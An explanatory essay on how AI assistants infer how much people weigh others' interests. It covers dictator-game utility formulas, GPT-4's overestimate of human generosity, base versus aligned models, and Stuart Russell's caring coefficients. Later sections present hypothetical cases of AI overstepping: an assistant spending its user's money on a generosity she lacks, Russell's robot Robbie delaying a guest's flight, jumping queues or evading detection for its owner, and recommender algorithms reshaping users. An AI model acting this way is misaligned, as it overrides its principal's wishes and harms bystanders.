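# Actual or endorsed altruism as the target when AI infers human preferences

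## What it means to infer how people weigh themselves against others

Preference inference means estimating what a person wants from their choices, words or other evidence. AI systems rely on it when they recommend, advise or act for someone. Many of the choices an assistant might take over from its user also affect other people, so the assistant needs to estimate how much those people matter to the user. Suppose a team leader has a $1,000 bonus to share with one colleague and tells her assistant to divide it "as I would", without giving a figure. The assistant has to estimate how she would split the money from her past choices, her messages and what it learned in training about how people behave.

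### From choices to preferences

Economists have long used the idea of revealed preference, which is that people's choices show what they prefer. If someone's choices are consistent enough, a utility function (a score for each outcome, higher for outcomes the person likes better) can represent those preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes how machine learning adopted this idea. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Since people choose imperfectly, such programs usually allow for noise. In the most common version, the probability that a person picks option c is proportional to exp(β·E[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is the expected utility of c and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 choice is random, and as β grows the person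 gets closer to always picking the option with the highest expected utility. The program then favours the utility functions that make the observed choices probable.

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, used the method to learn altruism. They had 300 US residents, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, play a timed cooking game. The player in the easier kitchen could pass onions to a worse-placed, computer-controlled chef, but this left less time to cook their own soups. In the opening round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per delivered soup and White participants 0.14. The researchers fitted a reward function to each group's play, without specifying in advance what sharing was worth to either group. The function for the Latino group put a higher value on an onion lying on the bridge between the kitchens. But these are group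 averages, and gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variance in sharing, so an assistant could infer little about a user's generosity from their demographic group alone.

### The dictator game and the weight formula

A cooking game mixes generosity with skill and time pressure. The dictator game removes both. One person, the "dictator", decides how to split a sum of money with another person, who has no say. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024) point out in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* that, because the recipient is passive, the gift depends on the dictator's preferences and not on beliefs about what the other player will do. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a player may refuse to cooperate out of selfishness or because they expect the other to refuse.

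A simple formula turns a gift into a weight. Let a, a number from 0 to 1, be the weight on others: how much another person's gains count in the giver's choice relative to the giver's own. The giver's utility is

U = (1 − a)·ln(kept share) + a·ln(given share)

The logarithm means that an extra dollar adds less the more its owner already has from the division. Write g for the given share, so that the kept share is 1 − g. At the best gift the derivative of U with respect to g is zero:

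−(1 − a)/(1 − g) + a/g = 0

Multiplying through by g(1 − g) gives a(1 − g) = (1 − a)g, which simplifies to g = a. The second derivative is negative everywhere between 0 and 1, so this is the only maximum, and the giver hands over exactly the share a. A 30% gift therefore implies a weight of 0.30, an even split implies 0.50, and a team leader with a weight of 0.30 would pass on $300 of the bonus.

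This equality depends on the logarithm. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, worked with a broader family of utility functions that has a second parameter, ρ, for how a person trades one payoff against the other. As ρ approaches 1 the person cares about the weighted total; when ρ is strongly negative, about whoever gets less. The logarithmic formula is the case ρ = 0. If each dollar given costs the giver a dollar, the best gift in this family satisfies

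g/(1 − g) = (a/(1 − a))^(1/(1 − ρ))

so the gift equals the weight only if ρ = 0 or the person is at one of the special points (0, ½ and 1).

The difference can be large enough to reverse a ranking. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) had 176 students divide tokens at varying prices, where passing a token might cost the giver more or less than it brought the recipient. They estimated a and ρ for groups of students with similar choices. For students who leaned towards equal payoffs, the estimated weight on the other person was about 0.35, which implies a gift of 38% when each dollar given costs the giver a dollar. For students who leaned towards the largest total, the weight was higher, at about 0.42, but the implied gift was only 28%. Separating the two parameters requires choices at several prices, so a single division of $10 is not enough.

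Fisman and colleagues collected such choices, 50 from each of 76 Berkeley undergraduates. Twenty of the students were perfectly selfish. Of the 45 for whom the researchers estimated parameters, only five fitted the logarithmic case; 22 leaned towards raising the total and 14 towards reducing differences. The formula therefore describes most people's decisions poorly, and is best treated as a convention for converting gifts into comparable numbers.

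According to Breitmoser, even the broader family captures giving only in the basic dictator game, not in extended versions. Choices also vary with wording. Capraro and colleagues describe an experiment with six all-or-nothing dictator games that had the same monetary payoffs and differed only in the verb for the available action. Altruistic choices ranged from 5% of participants with "boost" to 29% with "steal". Noise is a further difficulty because, as *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024) points out, altruistic choices have no benchmark like the option of highest expected value in a choice between lotteries. An observer therefore cannot tell from one odd gift whether the giver made a mistake or meant it.

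### Four meanings of "normative"

A weight estimated from what people do belongs to a descriptive model, a model of how people actually choose. A normative model is one of how people should choose by some standard, but at least four different standards are called normative. Suppose the team leader has $10 to divide with a stranger and usually gives $3 in such cases.

The self-interested benchmark in game theory is a gift of $0, because a dictator who cares only about her own money keeps all of it. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, note that this is also the equilibrium prediction of standard economic theory. Writers often call it the "rational" choice, which is misleading because giving $3 is also rational for someone who cares about the other person's payoff. Andreoni and Miller tested whether their students' choices were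 consistent, meaning that some well-behaved utility function could have produced them. Over 98% passed, though only about a quarter were selfish.

The social norm is to give $5. Niszczota and Antoniou asked 1,153 people, recruited as a representative British sample, to rate the social appropriateness of eleven ways to divide £10. Participants could earn a bonus if their rating matched the most common one, which gave them a reason to report the shared standard rather than their own preference. They rated the equal split most appropriate, whether a human divided the money or a language model did so on a human's behalf.

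People can recognise a norm and still fall short of it. In the model that Niszczota and Antoniou take from earlier work, a person who gives less than the norm feels discomfort equal to γ times the square of the shortfall, where γ is their sensitivity to norms. With a norm of $5, the person's best gift is 5 − 1/(2γ) dollars, if that is not negative. Someone with γ = 0.25 gives $3, as does someone with a weight of 0.30 in the logarithmic formula, so the gift alone does not show whether a person wants to avoid discomfort or cares about the recipient.

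The morally ideal gift depends on the moral theory. An impartial utilitarian values each dollar by the good it does, and so would have the team leader give all $10 if the leader is comfortable and the stranger is behind on the rent. Someone who thinks people may keep what they have earned could find nothing wrong with giving $0. Anyone who calls a model of altruism "normative" in the moral sense therefore has to name the theory.

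The person's own endorsed trade-off is the balance between her interests and other people's that she would approve for herself on reflection. For the team leader, it might be $4, even if the norm is $5 and she usually gives $3. *Nudging to donate organs*, a discussion of when it is legitimate to steer people's choices, illustrates the idea with a woman called Alice, who wants to donate her organs because it would save lives but also wants not to because of a religious belief. Each wish reflects only one consideration. Her true preference is the overall ranking she reaches by weighing the two herself, whatever an outsider thinks the right balance is. The $4 is likewise the team leader's own balance. If she would endorse giving $4, her usual $3 is a selfish lapse, meaning a choice more selfish than her own endorsed trade-off.

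Some economists use "normative" in a sense close to this last one. *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) defines revealed preferences as tastes that rationalise a person's observed actions, and normative preferences as those that represent the person's actual interests. The standard there is the person's own good, which may or may not include much concern for strangers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead discuss expected utility theory as a "normative standard" of rational agency, and stress that the theory does not specify which preferences are acceptable. The $0, $3, $4 and $5 gifts would all meet that standard.

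### Playing, predicting and acting for someone

Claims that a language model is "too altruistic" can refer to different behaviours, and evidence about one is weak evidence about another.

When a model takes the dictator's role itself, the experiment measures how generously it plays. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) gave eight models ten neutral wordings of the game, ten times each. Most models gave away about half, and some often gave more, whereas humans give about 28% on average according to a meta-analysis the paper cites. It is unclear whether this reflects generosity, since a model has no use for the money, and the paper lists the absence of self-interest among the possible explanations. The results were also sensitive to small changes in wording. Google's Gemini gave far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". Assigning a persona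 changes the task. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), models played older dictator games both with and without a persona, and in the persona runs their choices were compared with those of a player perfectly faithful to the persona.

Predicting how people play is a different task from playing. Capraro and colleagues gave chatbots the instructions from 108 real dictator game experiments and asked them to imagine 1,000 people facing the decision and estimate how many would make each choice. Compared with what the real participants had done, GPT-4's estimates of giving were too high. A model's own play does not show how well it predicts, because it could split every sum evenly and still correctly forecast that people give 28%.

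An AI that makes choices on a person's behalf, called a delegate, can estimate that person's preferences correctly and still fail to act on them. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) instructed models to adopt 24 profiles that gave different weights to the player's own payoff, others' payoffs, inequality and the environment. They then had the models play three social dilemmas and estimated the weights that best explained their moves. To avoid mistaking poor reasoning for a preference, they also estimated habits of choice, such as short-sighted planning and random slips, at the same time. The inferred weights broadly followed the instructions but diverged from them in ways that varied by model, game and type of concern. Weights from standard preference tests did not consistently predict what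 the models did in the dilemmas. A delegate may therefore have the correct profile in its instructions, answer test questions in line with it, and still weigh these concerns differently when its user's money is at stake.

In the bonus case, the assistant might give away $500 if it played for itself and expect its user to give $400. When acting for her, it might transfer $450, the only one of the three amounts that is actually paid.

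If her past choices point to $300, the $450 has three possible explanations. It may be an inference error, meaning the assistant has misjudged what she would do. It may be a welcome idealisation, which replaces her actual preferences with those she would have under better conditions, such as full information and time to reflect. Or it may be a substitution of values, which replaces her own standard with one she does not hold, perhaps a social norm or the developers' idea of decency.

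## Do language models overestimate human altruism?

An inference error is the easiest of the three explanations to test, because researchers can compare a model's forecasts of what people will do with what people actually did. Capraro and colleagues' forecasting study made this comparison for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and two other chatbots of the time, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat.

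### The dictator game benchmark

The 108 sets of instructions in the study's preprint came from 38 research articles and covered experiments in 12 countries. The researchers found them by searching the literature and asking other behavioural scientists, and included unpublished work to reduce publication bias. In 94 of the games, the dictator could give away any part of the money. In eight, the dictator could also take money from the recipient. The remaining six were the all-or-nothing games with different verbs.

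The 1,000 imaginary people in each prompt lived in the country where the experiment took place. In one American experiment, the dictator received an envelope with ten $1 bills and took out as many as they wanted. GPT-4 estimated that 200 people would leave nothing, 300 would leave $1 to $4, 350 would leave $5, 100 would leave $6 to $9 and 50 would leave all $10. GPT-4 had to estimate what people would do, and the prompt didn't mention what they should do or would like to do. Any gap between the estimates and the real choices is therefore a forecasting error, even if the more generous behavior is attractive as an ideal.

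Bard and Bing did much worse than GPT-4. Bard's answer, for instance, treated the dictator game as one in which the recipient can refuse the offer, and its numbers did not add up to 1,000. GPT-4 correctly predicted that dictators cluster at three points (giving nothing, half or everything), but it got the proportions wrong.

| | People | GPT-4's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Average gift, standard game | 30.6% | 42.4% |
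| Share of people who give nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Share who give half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Share who give everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |
| Share who act altruistically, all-or-nothing game with the verb "boost" | 5% | 36.8% |
| The same game with the verb "steal" | 29% | 55% |

The average-gift row covers all 94 standard games, and GPT-4's forecast was too high in 74 of them. The three rows below it cover the 41 experiments for which the researchers had the full distribution of gifts. Under the logarithmic formula, GPT-4's forecasts implied an average weight on others of about 0.42, while the actual gifts implied 0.31. An assistant that relied on these forecasts and had no information about the team leader would predict that she would pass on $424 of her $1,000 bonus, instead of the $306 implied by the actual gifts.

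Most of the excess comes from GPT-4 overestimating how many people give everything, rather than predicting that everyone is somewhat more generous. Each extra percentage point of such people adds a full point to the average gift, so raising their share from 8.5% to 21.6% adds about 13 points. GPT-4 also predicted too few selfish people and too few who split evenly. The shortage of even splits lowers the average by about 5 points.

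GPT-4's error was even larger when dictators could also take money. People in these games took money from the recipient on average, with a mean gift of −0.17, while GPT-4 predicted a mean gift of +0.18. It correctly predicted that a smaller share of people would give anything, with its forecast falling from 77.4% in the standard game to 55.5%. In the all-or-nothing games, GPT-4's forecasts were also far too high, for all six verbs. It correctly identified "steal" as the verb that makes people most altruistic, but failed to identify "boost" as the one that makes them least altruistic.

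### How solid the overestimate is

The 12 points are an average, and individual experiments vary a lot. In an experiment by Kamas and colleagues, people gave away 60%, while GPT-4 had predicted 17.5%. In one by Brañas-Garza, people gave 12%, and GPT-4 had predicted 52.5%.

Part of the gap also comes from one article, by Kuang and Bicchieri, which supplied sixteen of the standard games in the preprint's list of actual and predicted gifts. Judging by their labels ("Social norm, appropriate", "Social norm, should"), many of these games came with a message about proper conduct. In the seven games labeled "social norm", people gave an average of 27% and GPT-4 predicted 72%. Without the sixteen games, the average gap on the list shrinks from about 12 points to about 9, so the overestimate does not depend on this article. But GPT-4 was especially far off where the instructions seem to have mentioned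 a norm. It may have predicted that people would do as the message said, when most of them kept the larger part of the money.

The way the researchers recorded the answers may also have affected the distribution. They needed a figure for each 10% step, but GPT-4 often answered in ranges, so they spread the people in each range evenly over the steps it covered. In a Finnish experiment with €16, GPT-4 put 250 people in the range from €5 to €9 and described them as giving "about half". Spreading them evenly left only 62.5 at the 50% step. This flattens a peak at one half, so GPT-4 may have predicted more even splits than the recorded distribution shows.

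Spreading affects the average gift less. In the Finnish case, placing all 250 people at exactly one half would raise the predicted average from about 31% to about 33%. Spreading also can't explain the surplus of people who give everything, since GPT-4 listed them as a separate category in both answers that the preprint prints. Eleven of the 108 games had answers that did not fit the 10% steps, and the results were much the same when the researchers excluded them. The shortage of people who give half is still the least certain of the three differences. The preprint's comparison with games that allow taking puts GPT-4's share of these people in the standard game at 23.6%, which is close to the real share.

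Familiarity with the experiments made little difference. In the 69 standard games available online before 2021, whose results GPT-4 could have seen in training, people gave 29.2% and GPT-4 forecast 39.9%. GPT-4 also did no better on experiments from English-speaking countries. In a regression on features such as the length of the instructions, the number of citations and the use of student participants, none reliably predicted the size of the error.

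The version published in *Scientific Reports* is Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2025), *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models’ ability to predict*. It has 106 sets of instructions instead of 108 and adds a fourth chatbot, GPT-4o. Its main conclusion is still that GPT-4 underestimates self-interest and overestimates altruism, and GPT-4o does the same. The journal abstract omits the preprint abstract's claim that GPT-4 also underestimates inequity aversion, the preference for equal payoffs that shows up as even splits. This omission fits the doubts about the half-givers.

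The benchmark consists of instructions and real choices, so it measures how far a model's forecasts are from people's behaviour, but not how accurate people's own forecasts would be. Human forecasts could help explain the model's errors, because if people also overestimate each other's generosity, the model could have learned that common belief from what they write.

### Base and aligned models

Capraro and colleagues suggest two possible causes. GPT-4 may have learned an optimistic view of people from its training text, or later training, in which human raters score the model's answers, may have pushed it toward that view. Researchers could separate the two by comparing a base model, from before the later training, with the aligned model that this training produces. Outsiders can't do this for closed models like GPT-4 because the base version is unavailable.

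Open models may overestimate human altruism. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and aligned models on 10,050 decisions people made in multi-round games. In the bargaining game, two players took turns proposing how to divide a sum that lost value each round. In the persuasion game, a seller who knew a product's quality advised a buyer over 20 rounds. The other games were a price negotiation and two classic games, including the prisoner's dilemma, played ten times in a row.

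For each decision, the researchers gave the model the rules and the history up to that point. They recorded the probability it assigned to each possible next word, such as "accept" or "reject", and calculated how strongly these probabilities correlated with people's choices. In each pair of models, the one with the higher correlation counted as the winner.

Base models won 213 of the 235 valid comparisons with aligned models. They were ahead in all four groups of games, with 75 wins to 4 in bargaining and 81 to 13 in the repeated classic games. They also won about five times as often as aligned models both when the two received the same plain text and when they received the chat format designed for the aligned model. The difference therefore comes from the models rather than the prompt format.

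In simpler settings the result reversed. On 2,416 games with a single round and two options per player, aligned models won 57 pairs and base models won 14. On choices between lotteries, where there is no other player, aligned models won 62 to 28. The result also reversed within the longer games. Aligned models won 61 to 32 in the first round of bargaining, when there was no history, but base models won 82 to 4 from the second round on.

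Shapira and colleagues conclude that approval training gives models a "normative bias", meaning that they are better at predicting the behavior people endorse than the behavior people exhibit. There are several reasons not to take this as confirmation that aligned models expect too much altruism.

Their argument uses "normative" in two senses. They first use it for conduct that raters approve of, such as fairness and cooperation, to explain why aligned models fail in long games. But when they explain why these models succeed in short games, "normative" means the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Aligned models' predictions for the one-round games had an average correlation of 0.41 with the equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for base models.

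These standards can conflict. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to defect, but most raters would presumably approve of cooperation. In a dictator game, the equilibrium for someone who cares only about money is to give $0, whereas GPT-4 erred towards larger gifts. In games like these, a bias towards equilibrium would therefore partly cancel a bias towards generosity.

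The scoring method also cannot detect a uniform overestimate of generosity, because a correlation measures whether predictions rise and fall with the real choices, not whether their level is right. Suppose one model gives three offers acceptance probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and another gives them 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. The second model's predictions are 20 points higher throughout, but both models get the same score. Similarly, adding 12 points to every gift a model predicts in the dictator game would not change its score.

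The dictator game is also played once, with no history, like the settings in which aligned models did better. If the pattern Shapira and colleagues found extended to dictator games, approval training would improve forecasts of giving. They did not test this, and the pattern may not extend, because dictators choose an amount rather than one of two or three options. Still, their results do not by themselves explain GPT-4's error.

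A selfish persona did not help the aligned models either. When the researchers assigned one to both models in each pair for bargaining and negotiation, the base models still won 100 of 106 comparisons. One would expect the persona to narrow the gap if aligned models had failed only because they predicted that people would be too nice. They seem not to account for how people respond to earlier moves, for example by retaliating after a bad offer.

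Shapira and colleagues also cite Liu and colleagues' *Large language models assume people are more rational than we really are* (2025) for the finding that language models predict rational behaviour too often. This too is a different error from expecting too much altruism, and it is not evidence about how much models expect people to care about others. A model could make both errors, for example by assuming that people calculate carefully and care a great deal about others.

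### A possible cause: the approval tilt

Approval training could still distort forecasts of giving, and a simple formula shows how. In the standard method, raters' judgements produce a reward r(x) for each possible answer x. Training then looks for a new set of answer probabilities p(x) that earns a high reward without moving too far from the base model. It maximises

Σ p(x)·r(x) − β·Σ p(x)·ln(p(x)/p_base(x))

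The first sum is the average reward. The second measures the distance from the base model's probabilities, and β sets the price of that distance. (This β is a training setting, unrelated to the β for reliable choice in the formula for inferring preferences from noisy choices.) Since the probabilities must add up to 1, at the maximum the derivative with respect to each p(x) has to equal the same constant:

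r(x) − β·ln(p(x)/p_base(x)) − β = constant

Solving for p(x) gives

p_new(x) ∝ p_base(x)·exp(r(x)/β)

Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. Shapira and colleagues use this formula to explain why answers that raters dislike become rarer in aligned models, even when those answers describe what people often do.

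In an invented example, a base model assigns probability 0.5 to a person keeping everything, 0.4 to splitting evenly and 0.1 to giving everything, so the average gift is 30%. Suppose r/β is 0 for keeping everything and 1 for both generous options. The tilt then leaves the 0.5 unchanged and multiplies the other two numbers by e, or about 2.72, which gives 1.09 and 0.27. After rescaling, the probabilities are about 0.27, 0.58 and 0.15, and the average gift rises to 44%.

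The rise in the average resembles GPT-4's error, but the distribution does not. Even splits become much more common in the example, whereas GPT-4 expected fewer of them than there are. Other rewards would give other results, but only some could turn an accurate starting point into GPT-4's forecast. The ratio of people who give everything to people who give half is about 0.33 among real dictators and about 1.38 in the forecast. The tilt would have to multiply this ratio by 4.2, so raters would have had to strongly prefer giving everything to an even split. They would also have had to like the even split slightly less than keeping everything.

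These preferences would be odd, because the British participants in Niszczota and Antoniou's study rated the even split as the most appropriate division, and raters of chatbot answers probably have similar views. With the preprint's higher figure for half-givers, 23.6%, raters would no longer have to prefer keeping everything over an even split. But the ratio of people who give everything to people who give half would still have to rise almost threefold, so a simple preference for fair conduct does not produce GPT-4's pattern.

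What the training rewards may also depend on the task. The formula describes how often a model produces a given answer. If the model is playing the game, its answer is a gift, and raters may prefer generous gifts. But Capraro and colleagues had GPT-4 give an estimate for 1,000 people. In that case, training would favour the estimates raters prefer to read, and raters might reward accuracy, an optimistic tone or something else. How they judged such forecasts is unknown.

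There is some evidence that approval training makes models play more generously. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran base and instruction-tuned versions of the open Qwen 2.5 models, in six sizes, through a public goods game. Each of four players receives 20 tokens, and every token put into a common pot gives 0.4 tokens to each player, so a selfish player contributes nothing. The base versions' opening contributions were lower than the instruction-tuned versions' by about 12% of the endowment, after adjusting for model size and the other settings. Teo's paper is a working draft about one family of models. It shows that a tilt towards generosity can occur in how models play, but not that it affects their forecasts of other people.

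### Newer models

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models, and experiments with other games suggest that their overestimate is not a general property of language models. In *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) had three small open models play 121 one-round games that more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona had already played. The visitors cooperated 48% of the time. Although all three models were instruction-trained, the Llama model cooperated less than the visitors, at 40%, while the Qwen and Mistral models cooperated more, at 57% and 72%. When the researchers asked the Llama model for its choice straight away, its cooperation looked almost random. It came close to the human pattern only after they had it reason step by step and filtered out illogical answers.

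Larger errors also occur in the generous direction. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) told five small open models to act as human decision-makers over 100 rounds with changing partners. Several cooperated more than 80% of the time, while people cooperated 28.5% of the time. This is weak evidence because it comes from small models playing a single repeated game, but it does show that telling a model to behave like a human is not enough to ensure that it will.

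The most informative recent test is in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, four from OpenAI's GPT-5 series and four open ones, on the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to end the game. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 at each of six steps. Whoever ends the game takes 75% of the pot, and the other player gets the rest. The first player can take 30 points by ending the game immediately. If she passes and the other player ends it at the second step, she gets only 20, but if both pass and she ends it at the third, she gets 90. If both players cared only about their own points and expected the same of each other, the first player would end the game immediately.

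The models' default behaviour differed widely. GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-9B stopped almost every time at most steps. GPT-5.1 always passed in the version of the game that ends with an equal split, whereas GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, always stopped from the third step on. One company's default thus went from very cooperative to largely self-interested in two releases. Saponara and colleagues prompted the models both as participants and as experts predicting what participants would do. The choice of model affected the results more than the choice of prompt did, so the models differ in their predictions as well as in how they play.

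A selfish player may also pass in this game if they expect the other player to pass in return, so passing is not a pure sign of altruism. The results therefore cannot show how GPT-5.4 would do on the dictator game benchmark, but they make it risky to assume that a new model shares GPT-4's bias. People vary in their choices, so a model that always stops is too selfish compared with them, and one that always passes is too cooperative.

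Saponara and colleagues then tested a remedy. The people who had played the game had also taken a test of social value orientation, which uses simple allocation choices to score how much a person values others' outcomes relative to their own. The researchers gave the models scores from these players, one at a time, and asked them to choose accordingly. They weighted each answer by how common its score was among the players, and compared the resulting probabilities of stopping with the players' actual ones.

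The average error in these probabilities fell from 0.46 to 0.28 in the version that ends with an equal split, and from 0.32 to 0.24 in the version where both players get nothing if nobody stops. The largest single improvement was about 70%. Models with a higher score stopped less often at every step except the last step of the zero-ending version, as one would expect if they understood the score. At that last step, passing would have hurt both players, so a person who cares about the other player has even more reason to stop.

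These gains started from a low base. In the version with the zero ending, a player who tosses a coin at every step comes closer to human behaviour than six of the eight models did, even with the scores. In the other version, five of the eight models came closer than the coin-tossing player. Three models also failed most of the comprehension test that the human participants had taken, so they may not have understood the game. The models could use a measured weight on others, but they showed no stable weight of their own. When they took the social value orientation test without an assigned score, their results changed with the prompt and the order of the options.

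Work on other games also finds that one well-chosen measurement helps. In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a language model read records of past experiments and rate each participant from 0 to 10 on a range of traits. A second model used these ratings to simulate people in new experiments with different rules. The researchers did this for public goods games, multiparty bargaining and a game in which players request sums of money.

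In all three, a profile with only the most useful trait predicted how a group would behave better than no profile or a general description of a person. Longer profiles did not clearly improve the predictions further. Profiles taken from one type of game helped unevenly in another, and sometimes made predictions worse than using no profile.

An assistant that has to estimate how much weight its user puts on others is therefore probably better served by a small amount of relevant evidence than by a long description of the user. But a score from one type of choice may mislead it about another. Na and colleagues and Saponara and colleagues also report gains for groups of people, where errors about individuals can cancel out in the average. Those gains may not carry over to predicting what one particular person gives, which is what the team leader's assistant has to do.

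## The case for modelling people as they actually choose

On the simplest view, an assistant that gives away $450 when its user would have given $300 has made a mistake. Capraro and colleagues apply this view to GPT-4 and present its forecasts as evidence that AI can fail to infer human preferences accurately. The standard is revealed preference, so a model of someone's altruism is correct if it matches the trade-offs that person makes, and any extra generosity is an error, however admirable.

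### Choices as an outside check

A forecast of what a person will do can be tested against what she does. If the assistant predicts that the team leader will pass on $424 and she passes on $306, the forecast was wrong by $118. A claim about what she would endorse on reflection is harder to test. If she rejects the $424, a defender of the claim can reply that she has not reflected enough, or that her refusal is a selfish lapse. An assistant built on such claims could repeatedly overrule her without anything she does counting as evidence against it.

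In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that machines should aim only to realise human preferences, should start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and should treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them. Relying on behaviour gives the word "preference" a definite meaning. Russell argues that if a supposed preference had no effect on any choice a person made or might make, it would probably be meaningless to say that it exists.

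This test is broader than revealed preference in economics because it includes hypothetical choices as well as actual ones, such as what the team leader would choose after a week's thought. Russell describes a preference as the choice someone would make between two possible future lives after experiencing both in compressed form, like films. Real choices are only indirect evidence of preferences in this sense. His account therefore partly resembles idealisation, although he still requires evidence from behaviour.

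The check also gets weaker if the AI influences the choices. In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell argues that the algorithms selecting social media content learn to make users more predictable, instead of just adapting to their tastes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that many papers on recommender systems assume that people find most rewarding whatever they are most likely to engage with. By that measure, a system could look accurate because it had changed its users. If an assistant always suggested $424 and its user got used to accepting that amount, its forecasts would soon look excellent. Choices she made before the assistant suggested anything are better evidence.

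### Loyalty to the user

The team leader asked the assistant to divide the money "as I would". If it gives away $424 when she would have given $306, it spends $118 of her money on a preference she does not have. She might forgive a person who did this once by accident, but she would have more reason to object if the assistant did it by design, because it would be using someone else's judgement when she had asked for her own.

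In his essay, Russell defends this kind of loyalty by arguing that people are entitled to pursue their own objectives and machines are not. In the book, he gives the example of a robot in a vegetarian household. The robot has to predict what vegetarians want to eat, but it does not need to become a vegetarian. With its owner's permission, it could cook meat for the neighbours. Russell also adopts the economist John Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy, that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for that person. He adds that AI researchers should not decide what people's preferences should be.

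However, Russell rejects unlimited loyalty. He imagines a robot, Robbie, that serves only its owner, Harriet. When Harriet has two commitments on the same evening, Robbie delays one guest's plane. Russell argues that legal liability would not stop this, because it would give Robbie a reason to avoid detection. Even within the law, Robbie might jump queues, or ignore a passer-by's heart attack so that Harriet's ice cream does not melt. Russell concludes that it is hard to make a loyal AI work unless it also considers other people's preferences.

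Complete impartiality fails too. In another of Russell's stories, the robot Robbie leaves a hungry Harriet without dinner because people in Somalia need help more urgently. Nobody would buy such a robot, so he thinks it needs some loyalty to its owner, perhaps related to what she paid.

These limits apply to what Robbie does and do not require a false belief about Harriet. If she is indifferent to the passer-by, Robbie can know this and still help, because the passer-by's own interests count. Someone who defends accurate models can therefore accept that an assistant should sometimes refuse its user, but still hold that it should not imagine her to be kinder than she is.

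### The cost of expecting too much

Capraro and colleagues warn that expecting too much altruism may lead to disappointment, frustration and even social conflict, and to bad decisions in business and public policy. One of their examples is a charity or crowdfunding campaign that raises less than it expected. If a charity budgeted on GPT-4's average forecast and donors gave what people gave in the experiments, its income would be 28% below plan.

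The researchers drew these harms from earlier work rather than measuring them in their own study. They also warn that the opposite error, making others look too selfish, could discourage cooperation, since people often cooperate because they expect others to do the same. They are therefore arguing for accurate forecasts rather than pessimistic ones. Their argument applies most directly when someone relies on a forecast about other people, as when a colleague counts on a share of the team leader's bonus.

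### Russell's caring coefficients

Russell describes altruism with a simple model of two people, Alice and Bob. Let W be a person's own well-being, leaving aside any concern for the other. Alice's overall utility is

U_A = W_A + C_AB·W_B

where C_AB measures how much Alice cares about Bob. If it is zero, she is selfish, and if it is negative, she benefits from his misfortune. Bob's utility has the same form, with his own coefficient C_BA. A machine would learn these numbers from how the two behave.

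The coefficient is C = a/(1 − a), where a is the weight on others. If well-being is the logarithm of money, a weight of 0.306 corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.44 and a weight of 0.424 to about 0.74. GPT-4's forecasts thus imply that people value someone else's well-being at about three quarters of their own, while the real gifts imply less than half.

Robbie, who now serves both Alice and Bob, maximises the sum of their utilities:

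U_A + U_B = (1 + C_BA)·W_A + (1 + C_AB)·W_B

Each bracket contains a 1 because Robbie counts both people directly, so Bob's well-being still matters when Alice is completely selfish. If Robbie also overestimated how much Alice cares, Bob's well-being would get extra weight that neither person's preferences support.

Accurate models combined with this way of adding up utilities can penalise people for being kind. Suppose Alice is selfish and Bob values her well-being half as much as his own. Robbie then gives Alice's well-being a weight of 1.5 and Bob's a weight of 1, so with logarithmic well-being Alice gets $600 of a $1,000 sum and Bob gets $400. Russell accepts that the nicer person typically ends up with less, and says that Bob would resist any transfer back to him, but in this example Bob would welcome a small one. At the division with the highest total utility, a small transfer from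 Alice to Bob must raise his utility by as much as it lowers hers, because otherwise another division would have a higher total. Bob's own ideal division would leave him with $667.

Russell's account also stops being purely descriptive when preferences are malicious. He suggests that designers may cautiously put a "thumb on the scales" by ignoring the pleasure someone takes in another person's suffering. He again follows Harsanyi, who held that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt someone else.

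Envy and pride are harder to deal with. Suppose Alice cares about Bob, but also about how far ahead of him she is. With P for the strength of that second concern, her utility is

W_A + C·W_B + P·(W_A − W_B) = (1 + P)·W_A + (C − P)·W_B

Dividing by 1 + P does not affect her choices, so she behaves exactly like someone without pride or envy whose caring coefficient is (C − P)/(1 + P). If C is 0.5 and P is 0.2, the coefficient is 0.25, and she gives away $200 of $1,000. If Robbie ignored her concern for rank and used only the 0.5, he would give away $333, overestimating her altruism by $133 by the standard of revealed preference.

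Russell points out that a person who cares a lot about others but is envious is hard to tell from one who cares only a little, and that pride may be essential to self-esteem. He considers giving pride and envy little or no weight but does not decide, and his later essay lists relative preferences and the preferences of "evil individuals" among the open problems. He wants machines to learn people's preferences as they are, then apply a preference-utilitarian standard that may exclude some of those preferences.

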